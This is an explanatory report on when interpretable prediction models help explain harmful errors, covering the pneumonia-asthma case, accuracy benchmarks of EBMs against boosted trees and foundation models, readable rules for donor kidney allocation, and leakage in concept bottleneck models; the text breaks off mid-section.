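# When interpretable models fail in use, and why harmful AI errors are hard to explain

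## Interpretable models, opaque models and what explaining an error requires

A prediction model uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something nobody knows yet, such as whether a patient will die of pneumonia or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Experts once wrote such models by hand, as checklists and point scores. Machine learning fits them to records of past cases, and the result can be anything from three short rules to a neural network with billions of internal numbers. Hospitals, courts, banks and welfare offices use models from across this range.

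Researchers have argued since at least the early 1990s about how far people should rely on a model that nobody can read. Those who favor readable models hope that experts will catch mistakes before they do harm, and that people who are harmed can find out why. An expert looking for mistakes in advance needs to see inside the model, while someone explaining a mistake afterwards often has to look outside it, at where the data came from and what users did with the model's output.

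### Readable, unreadable and secret models

An interpretable-by-design model has a structure that a person can read, so nobody needs a second model to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes one that predicts whether the police will arrest a person within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

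An opaque model is too complex for people to understand by reading it. For example, anyone with access to a deep neural network that sorts X-rays can inspect its millions of numbers but will learn little from them. A closed model is simple enough to understand, but its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts used widely when Rudin wrote, appears to be closed, since its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. Rudin calls both kinds of model "black boxes", although only a closed model would become understandable if it were published.

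A rule can also be short and public and still make no sense to anyone. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call such rules nonintuitive, and discuss a study in which employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Reading the rule is not enough to decide whether an employer should use that pattern.

Developers often supply post-hoc explanations for the outputs of opaque models. A separate method produces such an explanation after the output, and it may not match what the model did. One common form is the counterfactual explanation, such as a bank telling a refused applicant that it would have approved the loan had her income been $5,000 higher. Another form, feature attribution, reports how far each input pushed the output up or down. SHAP and LIME are two widely used feature attribution methods.

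Models tend to go wrong on inputs unlike those they learned from. An edge case is a rare input that the training data or the designers' assumptions hardly covered, such as a 103-year-old in a pneumonia dataset with very few patients over 95. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data as a whole and the data the model is used on. For example, a hospital's new X-ray equipment might change every image slightly, so that a model trained on the old images loses accuracy.

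This report uses three measures of performance. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If a mortality model has an AUC of 0.86, then in 86% of pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died. AUC measures only ranking, so a hospital that sets a cut-off for raising an alarm also needs to know the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags. If the model flags 80 of 100 patients who go on to die, its sensitivity is 80%. A false positive is a flagged case without the property in question, here a patient flagged as likely to die who would have recovered anyway.

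### An additive model, curve by curve

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an interpretable model that adds up one learned curve per input, plus some curves for pairs of inputs. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released it as free software from Microsoft. Its formula is

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here y is the outcome, for example 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not. E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability p that y is 1. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which the model adds the separate contributions. The constant b is the baseline for every patient. Each f_i is a curve for one input, such as age. Each f_ij covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer, and the software draws it as a heat map. If every curve were a straight line and there were no pairs,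 the formula would be ordinary logistic regression.

The software learns the curves by boosting, which corrects the remaining error in many tiny steps. The 2019 version worked on one input at a time, in rotation, so that the order of the inputs would not matter. To make a prediction, the software uses each curve as a lookup table to find its height at the patient's value, then adds the heights and converts the sum back into a probability.

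Caruana, Lou and colleagues had already applied the algorithm behind the EBM to pneumonia in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They wanted to let a hospital admit patients at high risk of death and treat the rest as outpatients. Their data covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, with 46 inputs for each patient, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. They trained the model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

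The age curve is flat at about −0.27 below 50, reaches zero near 70, then climbs quickly to +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. Zero means no change from the average, and each point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more. With a base rate near one in ten, b is about −2.2. An 86-year-old with such a fever and nothing else unusual scores −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of about 30%.

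Other curves reflect hospital routine as much as illness. Risk is lower for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was not tested, presumably because doctors skipped the test for patients who looked well. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded value in that range. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. The heat map for age and cancer shows a pattern that a separate curve for each could not. Among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk, while among the others, risk rises with age.

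All this describes exactly what the model computes, but it does not measure how age affects the lungs. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or dropping an input and retraining would change the remaining curves, because the inputs are correlated. The software's makers changed its default training settings in February 2024, which may also alter the learned curves, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page.

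On the pneumonia test patients, readability cost nothing in accuracy:

| Model | Can a person read it? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single curves only | Yes | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 |

The spread is less than 0.02. Caruana and colleagues did not retrain a neural network for this comparison, but they report that networks from the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data. That margin would put the networks level with the best additive model or slightly ahead.

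### The asthma term

Those networks came out of a large mid-1990s project that evaluated machine learning for healthcare. On another of the project's datasets, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which made the network a strong candidate for a clinical trial. Then a less accurate system that learned readable rules produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

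The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the same pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who badly needed hospital care.

The team assumed that the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have fixed that error, for instance by retraining the network without the asthma input, but they could not find out what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received prompt treatment and so also looked safe. The team chose logistic regression, whose asthma weight anyone could see and change.

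Two decades later, the additive model learned the asthma pattern again, as one small graph among 56 terms. An expert can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Because each graph averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents an editing tool for such models. With it, a doctor can change the asthma score from −0.2 to 0 and log a reason. Caruana and colleagues show that the edit is possible but do not report a hospital using the edited model.

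The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. This is better evidence for readable models than the asthma case, because the readable model exposed a likely error that no one was looking for.

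Still, someone has to recognise the error. Selbst and Barocas observe that the asthma error was easy to spot because asthma's link to breathing is so familiar. If the model had linked skin cancer to survival, a doctor could not have told whether the link was an artefact or a discovery. Test scores would not have exposed the error either, because the test patients came from the same hospitals under the same routines, so keeping the asthma pattern improves a model's AUC. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore calls the unedited model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

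Deleting the term also only partly repairs the model. The model then assigns asthma patients average risk, but Caruana and colleagues state that without hospital care these patients' risk is much higher than average. Researchers cannot get the right figure from the records, because most of the asthma patients in them received that care.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin generalizes from experiences like this one to a rule that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, rather than explanations attached to models they cannot. Her central argument is that a post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model of the original. It must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, the reader cannot tell which cases are in the other 10%.

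Even an explanation model that matches the original model's outputs may compute them differently. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race, yet both inputs correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has studied. An explanation model could therefore reproduce the outputs well with a rule that a defendant will reoffend because he is black, although the original doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook this kind of explanation for the original's calculation when it accused COMPAS of racial bias in 2016.

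Complex models that need many inputs are also more vulnerable to data-entry errors. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, well over half of all forms will contain an error. The three-rule list quoted earlier needs only age, sex and prior offences, and it made prediction errors at similar rates to COMPAS on the Florida data.

Rudin expects that interpretable models can often match the accuracy of black boxes. A finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large and varied set of them probably includes an interpretable one. She offers this "Rashomon set" argument as a reason to search for such a model, not as proof that one exists. On this basis, she proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers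 of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

She concedes that interpretable models take more computation and more expert time, and that companies have little reason to sell a formula that fits on a card. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but she bases this on her own projects in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, and much of that work used tabular data. Like her, Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, reject post-hoc explanation, which they call "fool's gold", but they hold that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate. Benchmark tests can partly settle this dispute.

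### What a person harmed by an error may ask

Rudin also remarks that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. A harmful error usually involves both. Suppose a hospital had used the additive model without removing the asthma term, and admitted everyone with a predicted risk above 9%. The hospital sends home a man with pneumonia who has asthma but is otherwise average, and he dies. His family may ask how the model works, why it gave him that score, and why the score was wrong.

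The graphs show how the model works. The patient's list of contributions shows why he got his score. The other terms cancelled out, and asthma subtracted 0.2, which lowered his predicted risk from 10% to about 8%. Both explanations are exact because the model only adds up these terms, but neither explains why the score was wrong. To explain the error, somebody has to tell the family that earlier asthma patients survived because they went to intensive care, and that the hospital used their survival as grounds for withholding the same care.

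*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) gives this diagnosis in general terms. Doctors wanted to know what would happen if they sent a patient home, but the model had learned to predict what happens under usual practice. The paper criticizes Caruana and colleagues for patching the weights instead of declaring the model unfit for that question. The objection to the patch is fair, but it is a little harsh on the 2015 study, which has a section warning against causal readings and made the asthma problem widely known.

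The same gap appears when the fault is in the target variable, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) discusses an algorithm, investigated by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, that American hospitals used to identify patients who needed extra care. The algorithm predicted costs, which served as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because Black patients had worse access to care. The algorithm therefore rated them as healthier than they were. A feature attribution would correctly have listed cost as important, but it would not have shown that a low cost could mean untreated illness.

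Post-hoc methods mostly address why a model gave an output, and people can easily read too much into the answer. In a study with a conversational explanation system, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) found that participants generally understood what an explanation stated outright but tended to fill in information it did not convey. A surprising output may also be correct. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) treats requests from people who expected a different output as a separate class, and notes that the explanation may show that the person's intuition was wrong. Calling an output an error requires evidence from outside the model, such as what later happened to the patient.

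Some engineers now treat explaining failures as a problem in its own right. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes circumstances that are enough to reproduce a failure from circumstances whose removal would have prevented it, and tests its method in two driving simulators. An engineer can know how to reproduce a simulated crash without knowing how to prevent it. *From Features to Actions* (2026) examines AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. It reports that feature attribution could not locate where a run had gone wrong, but analysis of the step-by-step record could.

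Both methods require something a patient or loan applicant rarely has, either a simulator in which to rerun the event or a full log of it. Selbst and Barocas similarly argue, from a legal perspective, that understanding why a model has the rules it does requires an account of how people developed it, including the options they considered and dropped. Where such records exist, the developer or operator holds them.

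## Accuracy tests of interpretable and opaque models on tabular data

Most of the evidence on whether interpretable models predict less accurately than opaque ones concerns tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per recorded fact. Hospital records, loan applications and welfare files usually take this form. On average, interpretable models are less accurate. The gap is large for linear models and smaller for EBMs, though how much smaller depends on which opaque model they are compared with.

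Interpretable models are compared against two kinds of opaque model. One is boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The best-known versions are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) works the same way but limits each tree to one or two inputs. Ordinary boosted trees can combine too many inputs at once for the result to be plotted.

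A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a huge number of tables, often synthetic. It uses the labelled rows of a new dataset as context to predict the remaining rows, without further training. Prior Labs (2026) wrote in *TabPFN-3* that such models had displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium benchmarks within a year. Prior Labs sells one of these models, but the public leaderboards show the same result.

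### Elo scores and the leaderboards

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, excluding duplicates, artificial data and tables unrelated to a real prediction task. They ran 16 models, most in three versions: with default settings, with tuned settings, and as an ensemble that blends several tuned copies.

They rank the models by Elo score, a system from chess. Two models play a match on each dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, it should win this share of their matches:

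$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time against it, a 200-point lead corresponds to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so TabArena fixes the scale by giving a random forest with default settings 1,000 points.

In 2025, with tuning and ensembling, EBM scored 1,292 and LightGBM scored 1,532, so LightGBM would be expected to win about 80% of their matches. With default settings, EBM (1,202) was about level with LightGBM (1,206) and slightly behind XGBoost (1,229). CatBoost (1,432) was far ahead of all three.

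By October 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 99 entries. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce it in a report on their own foundation model, which ranks 11th. These are the rows that matter here:

| TabArena entry, October 2026 | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
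| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| EBM, default settings | 1,192 | 1,245 | 1,043 |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

Classification means predicting a category, such as whether a borrower repays, and regression means predicting a number, such as a price. Over all 51 datasets, the EBM should lose to LightGBM about 71% of the time and to Kumo-Tabular about 98% of the time. It should beat the linear model about 82% of the time.

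The EBM does much better at classification, where LightGBM should beat it in about 66% of matches, than at regression, where LightGBM should beat it in about 89%. But there are only 13 regression datasets, so the EBM's regression score is uncertain by well over 100 points. Its overall score also fell by 38 points between 2025 and 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean the EBM got worse, because an Elo score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

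TabArena includes only datasets on which a random split into training and test rows makes sense, and Erickson and colleagues left distribution shift for later work. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 datasets, some with time-ordered or grouped splits, so a model might be trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. BeyondArena sets the score of XGBoost with default settings at 1,000, so its scores are not directly comparable with TabArena's.

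On BeyondArena's 44 regression datasets, Kumo-Tabular has the highest score at 1,498, compared with 1,170 for tuned and ensembled LightGBM and 793 for the tuned and ensembled linear model. Given the gap between their scores, the linear model should beat Kumo-Tabular on fewer than one dataset in fifty. On the 98 classification datasets, Kumo-Tabular scores 1,405 and the linear model scores 949, so the linear model should win on about one in fifteen.

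Linear models come closer to the other models on BeyondArena than on TabArena. For regression, the best linear entry is 36 points behind a default random forest on BeyondArena and 565 points behind it on TabArena. Simple models may hold up better on BeyondArena's harder splits, but its datasets also differ from TabArena's in size and number of columns, which could also explain the smaller gap. BeyondArena's leaderboard has no EBM entry, so it doesn't show how well EBMs handle time-ordered data.

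### How large the losses are

Elo counts wins but ignores their size. TabArena therefore also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. In October 2026, improvability was 20.6% for the tuned and ensembled EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 33.8% for the linear model.

For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena defines error as 1 minus AUC. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.86, its error is 0.14, and a best method with 20.6% lower error has an AUC of about 0.89. That difference is about twice the whole spread between the models in the pneumonia study, but it compares the EBM with whichever of 99 entries did best on that dataset, which nobody could have picked in advance. The EBM's average gap to the best method is only 3.5 percentage points larger than LightGBM's (in 2025 the difference was 6.1 points). Most of the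 accuracy that a user gives up by choosing an EBM would therefore also be lost by choosing LightGBM.

An ensembled entry that blends several EBMs is harder to read than a single EBM. By default, TabArena averages eight copies of even an untuned EBM, each trained on a different part of the data. A hospital that wants one set of graphs to check and edit might therefore get slightly less accuracy than the leaderboard shows.

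### A pattern that a sum cannot learn

Part of the gap has a simple mathematical cause. Suppose that either of two medicines cures an illness, but that they cancel each other out when a patient takes both:

| Medicine A | Medicine B | Recovers? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or". A model that adds up separate contributions starts from a baseline b and adds u for medicine A and v for medicine B. The four patients score b, b + u, b + v and b + u + v. The scores of the two who recover add up to 2b + u + v, and so do the scores of the two who don't. Whatever u and v are, no cut-off can have both recoveries above it and both failures below it, so the model gets at most three patients right. Replacing straight lines with flexible curves does not help, because an input with two possible values uses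 only two points on the curve, and a straight line can already pass through any two such points.

A pair term solves this. Its heat map has four cells, one for each row of the table, and the model can set each cell separately, for example to +1 for exactly one medicine and −1 for none or both. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that pair terms matter in practice. An earlier study had found that another additive model, IGANN, could beat the EBM, but Billa and colleagues found that the EBM often did better. They attribute the difference to the earlier study switching off the EBM's pair terms.

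Pair terms can't capture interactions that depend on three inputs together. If patients recovered only after taking exactly one or all three of three medicines, a heat map of any two wouldn't help predict recovery, because the outcome would still depend entirely on the third. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly as inputs are added. The pneumonia model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs, and using more would have made it harder to read.

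Other readable models can handle this interaction. A small decision tree that checks for medicine A and then medicine B gets all four patients right and is easy to follow. An expert who knew about the interaction could also add a column for "took exactly one of the two", and then even a linear model would succeed. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that TabArena uses the columns as they are, without this kind of help, and that engineering better ones could change the ranking. Rudin's approach relies on experts spending time on a model, so the leaderboards probably underrate what it can achieve, although opaque models would gain from better columns too.

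### Readable models compared with each other

Billa and colleagues ran the broadest comparison limited to readable models, on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets. They tested twelve different methods, ranging from linear regression to symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. They count sixteen because they list nine for regression and seven for classification, and four appear in both groups. They capped decision trees at six levels because a deeper tree can have hundreds of branches, too many to read easily.

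In regression, the EBM ranked first, followed by symbolic regression, IGANN and a polynomial model, with plain linear models near the bottom. The actual scores of the EBM and symbolic regression, however, did not differ significantly. In classification, the EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods were too close to rank reliably. The researchers also tried to predict the best method from a dataset's properties, such as its size and how linear it is. This worked fairly well for regression but hardly at all for classification, so an analyst with a classification problem may have to try several methods.

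They then made the test data differ from the training data. For regression, they held back a quarter of the range of outcomes. A model of house prices, for example, would learn from the cheaper three quarters of houses and then have to price the most expensive ones. For classification, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two. In regression, the EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while the polynomial model and the decision trees fell in the ranking. A decision tree predicts an average of training cases, so it can't predict a price above the highest in its training data. Lasso, a linear model that drops weak inputs, did relatively well. In classification, the methods remained hard to tell apart.

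These results are rankings, and a method can keep its rank even when the accuracy of every method falls sharply. Billa and colleagues also tested no opaque model, so we cannot tell from their results whether readable models cope better with shift than boosted trees do. They simulated a mild, simple kind of shift that changes how common the outcomes are, whereas a hospital that changes its treatment routines alters what the inputs mean.

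### Many models of equal accuracy

The best argument on the other side is Rudin's point about the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose error is close to the lowest possible. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 test cases right, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a model at 79% and one at 81% are practically tied.

Rudin expects one of the models that tie on accuracy to be simple. This tends to be right when the outcome involves a lot of chance and the data's columns are already meaningful, as with criminal records. No model can predict well whether a particular person will be arrested within two years, so Rudin's three-rule list does about as well as COMPAS. Billa and colleagues found something similar with decision trees. A program that searches for the best small tree produced trees that were much smaller than the standard method's and predicted nearly as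 well, although the search took about 100 times as long. They also found that all the methods did about equally well when one input closely tracked the outcome.

The bet on an interpretable model fails more often when chance plays little part and the inputs interact. TabArena's regression datasets include the noise that wing sections make in a wind tunnel, the strength of concrete and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. Physical laws govern these quantities closely, so models keep getting more accurate as they capture more of the interactions, which is probably one reason linear models do so badly there. More data also shrinks the set of models that look tied. With 100,000 test cases, the margin of error falls to about 0.25 points, and models that looked tied on fewer cases can be told apart. Symbolic regression showed this pattern in Billa and colleagues' tests, doing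 very well on small datasets and losing ground on large ones. They blame a selection rule that favours short formulas too strongly.

Kruschel and colleagues, in an earlier study that focused on additive models, argued against a strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Billa and colleagues call this evidence strong, though they note that it came from a narrow selection of datasets. The leaderboards are consistent with it. Under a strict trade-off, the readable model would always be less accurate, but in 2025 an EBM had the lowest error of any entry on two of TabArena's 51 datasets. On BeyondArena, linear models have a worse average rank than tuned and ensembled random forests, but they beat them on a measure that rewards occasional finishes near the top. A developer who starts with an opaque model on the assumption that it will be more accurate is therefore skipping an easy test,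 though a regulator would also be mistaken to assume that a readable model will always be just as good.

### Readable rules for donor kidneys

A leaderboard average is a poor guide to how much a particular decision would lose by using an interpretable model. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Transplant organisations offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. Some kidneys are refused so many times that they deteriorate, and in 2023 nearly 30% of recovered kidneys were never transplanted. An organisation can depart from the order to place a kidney quickly, but this is unfair to the patients it passes over.

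The researchers predicted whether any of the first 100 patients on the list would accept a kidney. They assigned a loss of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and a loss of 0.5 to needlessly taking an easy-to-place one out of it. If p is the probability that one of the first 100 patients accepts, the expected loss is 1 − p for keeping the kidney in the normal order and 0.5p for taking it out. These are equal at p = 2/3, so a kidney should leave the normal order when p is below 2/3.

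They used two readable models, a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. For each rule they calculated a 99% confidence interval from kidneys not used to make it, and they let a rule decide only if the whole interval was on one side of 2/3. For example, among kidneys with a very poor quality score, heavy scarring and damaged blood vessels, the tree's interval for early acceptance ran from 3% to 7%, so the rule takes them out of the normal order. For kidneys with a good quality score but some scarring, the interval ran from 49% to 71%, so the tree gave no decision. When neither model gave a decision, or the two disagreed, the system deferred the kidney to someone else. In the study, XGBoost stood in for that person.

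The rules settled 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys:

| Test kidneys | Share | Average cost, XGBoost | Average cost, readable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models gave the same decision | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Only the tree gave a decision | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 |
| Only the rule set gave a decision | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| Deferred | 6.5% | 0.202 | No decision |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.131 | 0.143, with XGBoost deciding the deferred ones |

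Overall, the system cost 9.1% more than using XGBoost for everything. About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys on which only one readable model gave a decision. Deferring those as well would have cut the extra cost to 3.1%, but the rules would then have settled only 79.4% of cases.

XGBoost made the deferred decisions in both columns, so the 9.1% doesn't measure how much worse the results are without an opaque model. The decision tree's result when it had to decide every kidney alone is a better guide. Its average cost was 0.151, about 15% more than XGBoost's, and it was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost.

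XGBoost was right on 70.4% of the 1,393 deferred kidneys, well below its 85.3% on the kidneys where the readable models agreed but above its roughly 65% where only one of them gave a decision. The tree and the rule set have no scores on the deferred kidneys because neither gave a decision for 1,043 of them and they gave opposite decisions for the other 350. The study therefore cannot show that XGBoost is better than a readable model on these kidneys. It also cannot show how a human expert would have done.

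In return, people can check 113 rules instead of thousands of separate decisions. This matters because the target variable records which kidneys surgeons accepted, and these may not be the ones they should have accepted. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the rules with medical literature, and it suggested reversing eight of them. Six take kidneys with signs of acute injury out of the normal order, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys often work well after transplantation. The researchers had told the agent to prioritize rules of this kind, so the result is weak evidence that an audit would find such problems unprompted. Doctors have not yet reviewed the agent's suggestions.

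## Concept bottleneck models on unfamiliar images

The readable models in the previous section depend on columns that already mean something, such as age or a kidney's quality score. A photograph has only colour values, often hundreds of thousands of them, and nobody could read a formula over those values, however simple. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predict named concepts from the image and then predict the answer from the concepts. An expert who sees a wrong concept can correct it, and the model then revises its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) that in many of the more accurate designs, corrections help much less on images unlike the training images, where the model makes the most mistakes and corrections should be most useful.

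### From pixels to concepts to species

Suppose a CBM has to tell a red-winged blackbird from a Brewer's blackbird. The males of both species are mostly black, but the red-winged blackbird has a red patch on its wing. The model works in two steps:

$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c)$$

Here x is the photograph. The function g is a deep neural network that turns x into a list c of concept scores between 0 and 1, such as 0.97 for "black breast" and 0.2 for "red on the wing". The function f, often a weighted sum, turns the scores into a species y. A person can read a weighted sum, but g is as opaque as any other image classifier. Training usually requires photographs labeled with both the species and each concept.

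Suppose f sets the log odds of a red-winged blackbird at −2 + 4 × the score for red on the wing. The wing is in shade, so g gives a score of only 0.2, which makes the log odds −1.2 and the probability 23%. A birdwatcher who can make out the red patch corrects the score to 1, which raises the log odds to 2 and the probability to 88%. If the bottleneck works as intended, every wrong answer comes from either a wrong concept score or a bad weight in f, and a person can check both.

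### Scores that carry more than their names

The bottleneck often does not work as intended. While learning to name the species, g might come to score "black breast" at 0.97 for red-winged blackbirds and 0.93 for Brewer's blackbirds. Anyone reading the scores would conclude that both birds have black breasts, while f could use the small difference to choose the species. This is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it, task leakage, as

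$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Ĉ_i is the model's representation of concept i, C_i is the true label and Y is the correct answer. The true label "black breast" cannot separate the two blackbirds, so a score that can separate them must contain other information. The concepts the model reports therefore only partly explain its answer.

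Researchers can expose leakage by giving a model concepts that could not explain its correct answers. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) did this with newer CBMs that need no human concept labels. These CBMs take a list of words, and a separate model trained on images and text rates how well each word fits each image. The team replaced sensible words with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and then with terms from Roman law. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the models still classified at least 85% of the images correctly.

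The cause is that these models apply two matrices in a row, which is equivalent to applying one. A fixed network first turns the image into features h. One matrix, W_c, turns the features into concept scores, and another, W_f, turns the scores into the answer, W_f W_c h. With enough concepts, training can choose W_f to make up for whatever W_c did, so the concept words hardly matter. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step before the concept scores, which prevents the two matrices from merging. Early CBMs already had such a step, so this result does not show that every CBM ignores its concepts.

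Another test is to correct the model's concepts, which should improve any answer that depends on them. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this test to Label-free CBM, one of the designs that Tapli and colleagues criticize. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, fell from 86.7% before any corrections to 77.8% after 50. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because the model's concept scores are not yes-or-no values and the tester has to decide what number stands for "yes".

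Researchers have also covered up the part of an image that shows a concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that CBMs still gave scores for concepts that were completely hidden. This is weaker evidence of leakage, because a birdwatcher who recognized the head could also guess the colour of a hidden wing. But it means a high score for "red on the wing" doesn't prove that the model detected red there.

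### Incomplete concepts and the bypass

Developers often let extra information through on purpose, because their list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured the effect of an incomplete list on CUB, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, by cutting the concepts from 112 to 22. The remaining concepts describe the bill, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern, but not wing colour. A model that relied on them alone could easily confuse the two blackbirds. The researchers also cut the concepts for AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, from 85 to 9.

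One popular remedy is the concept embedding model (CEM). It represents each concept by a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single score. For "black breast", the CEM computes one embedding c⁺ for the case that the breast is black and another, c⁻, for the case that it is not. It then mixes them according to the probability p that the breast is black:

$$\hat{c} = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}$$

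The CEM computes both embeddings from the photograph, so they can encode details that no concept describes, including the red patch. These details can then bypass the bottleneck. Other designs create a bypass by including unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores.

These are the accuracies on familiar images, before any corrections:

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
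|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Plain CBM, no bypass | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| CEM, with bypass | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM, with gated bypass | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

With the full list of concepts, the plain CBM is about as accurate as the ordinary network, which fits Rudin's view that a readable model need not be less accurate. But the bird labels make this accuracy easier to reach than it would be in practice, because the researchers used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so that the concepts would fully determine the species. When the list is incomplete, the plain CBM loses 11 to 15 points of accuracy, while the CEM loses at most about 2.

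### Why corrections help less on noisy images

To simulate distribution shift, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mainly used "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. It affected at most 10% of the values in an image, so a person could still recognize the bird. They also used blurred, shrunken and geometrically distorted images. In another test, models trained on plain handwritten digits were tested on colour photographs of digits.

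Before any corrections, noise ruins plain and bypass models alike. On the animal photographs with all 85 concepts, the plain CBM's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 16.0%. The models differ in how well they recover when someone corrects the concepts. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with 143 concepts:

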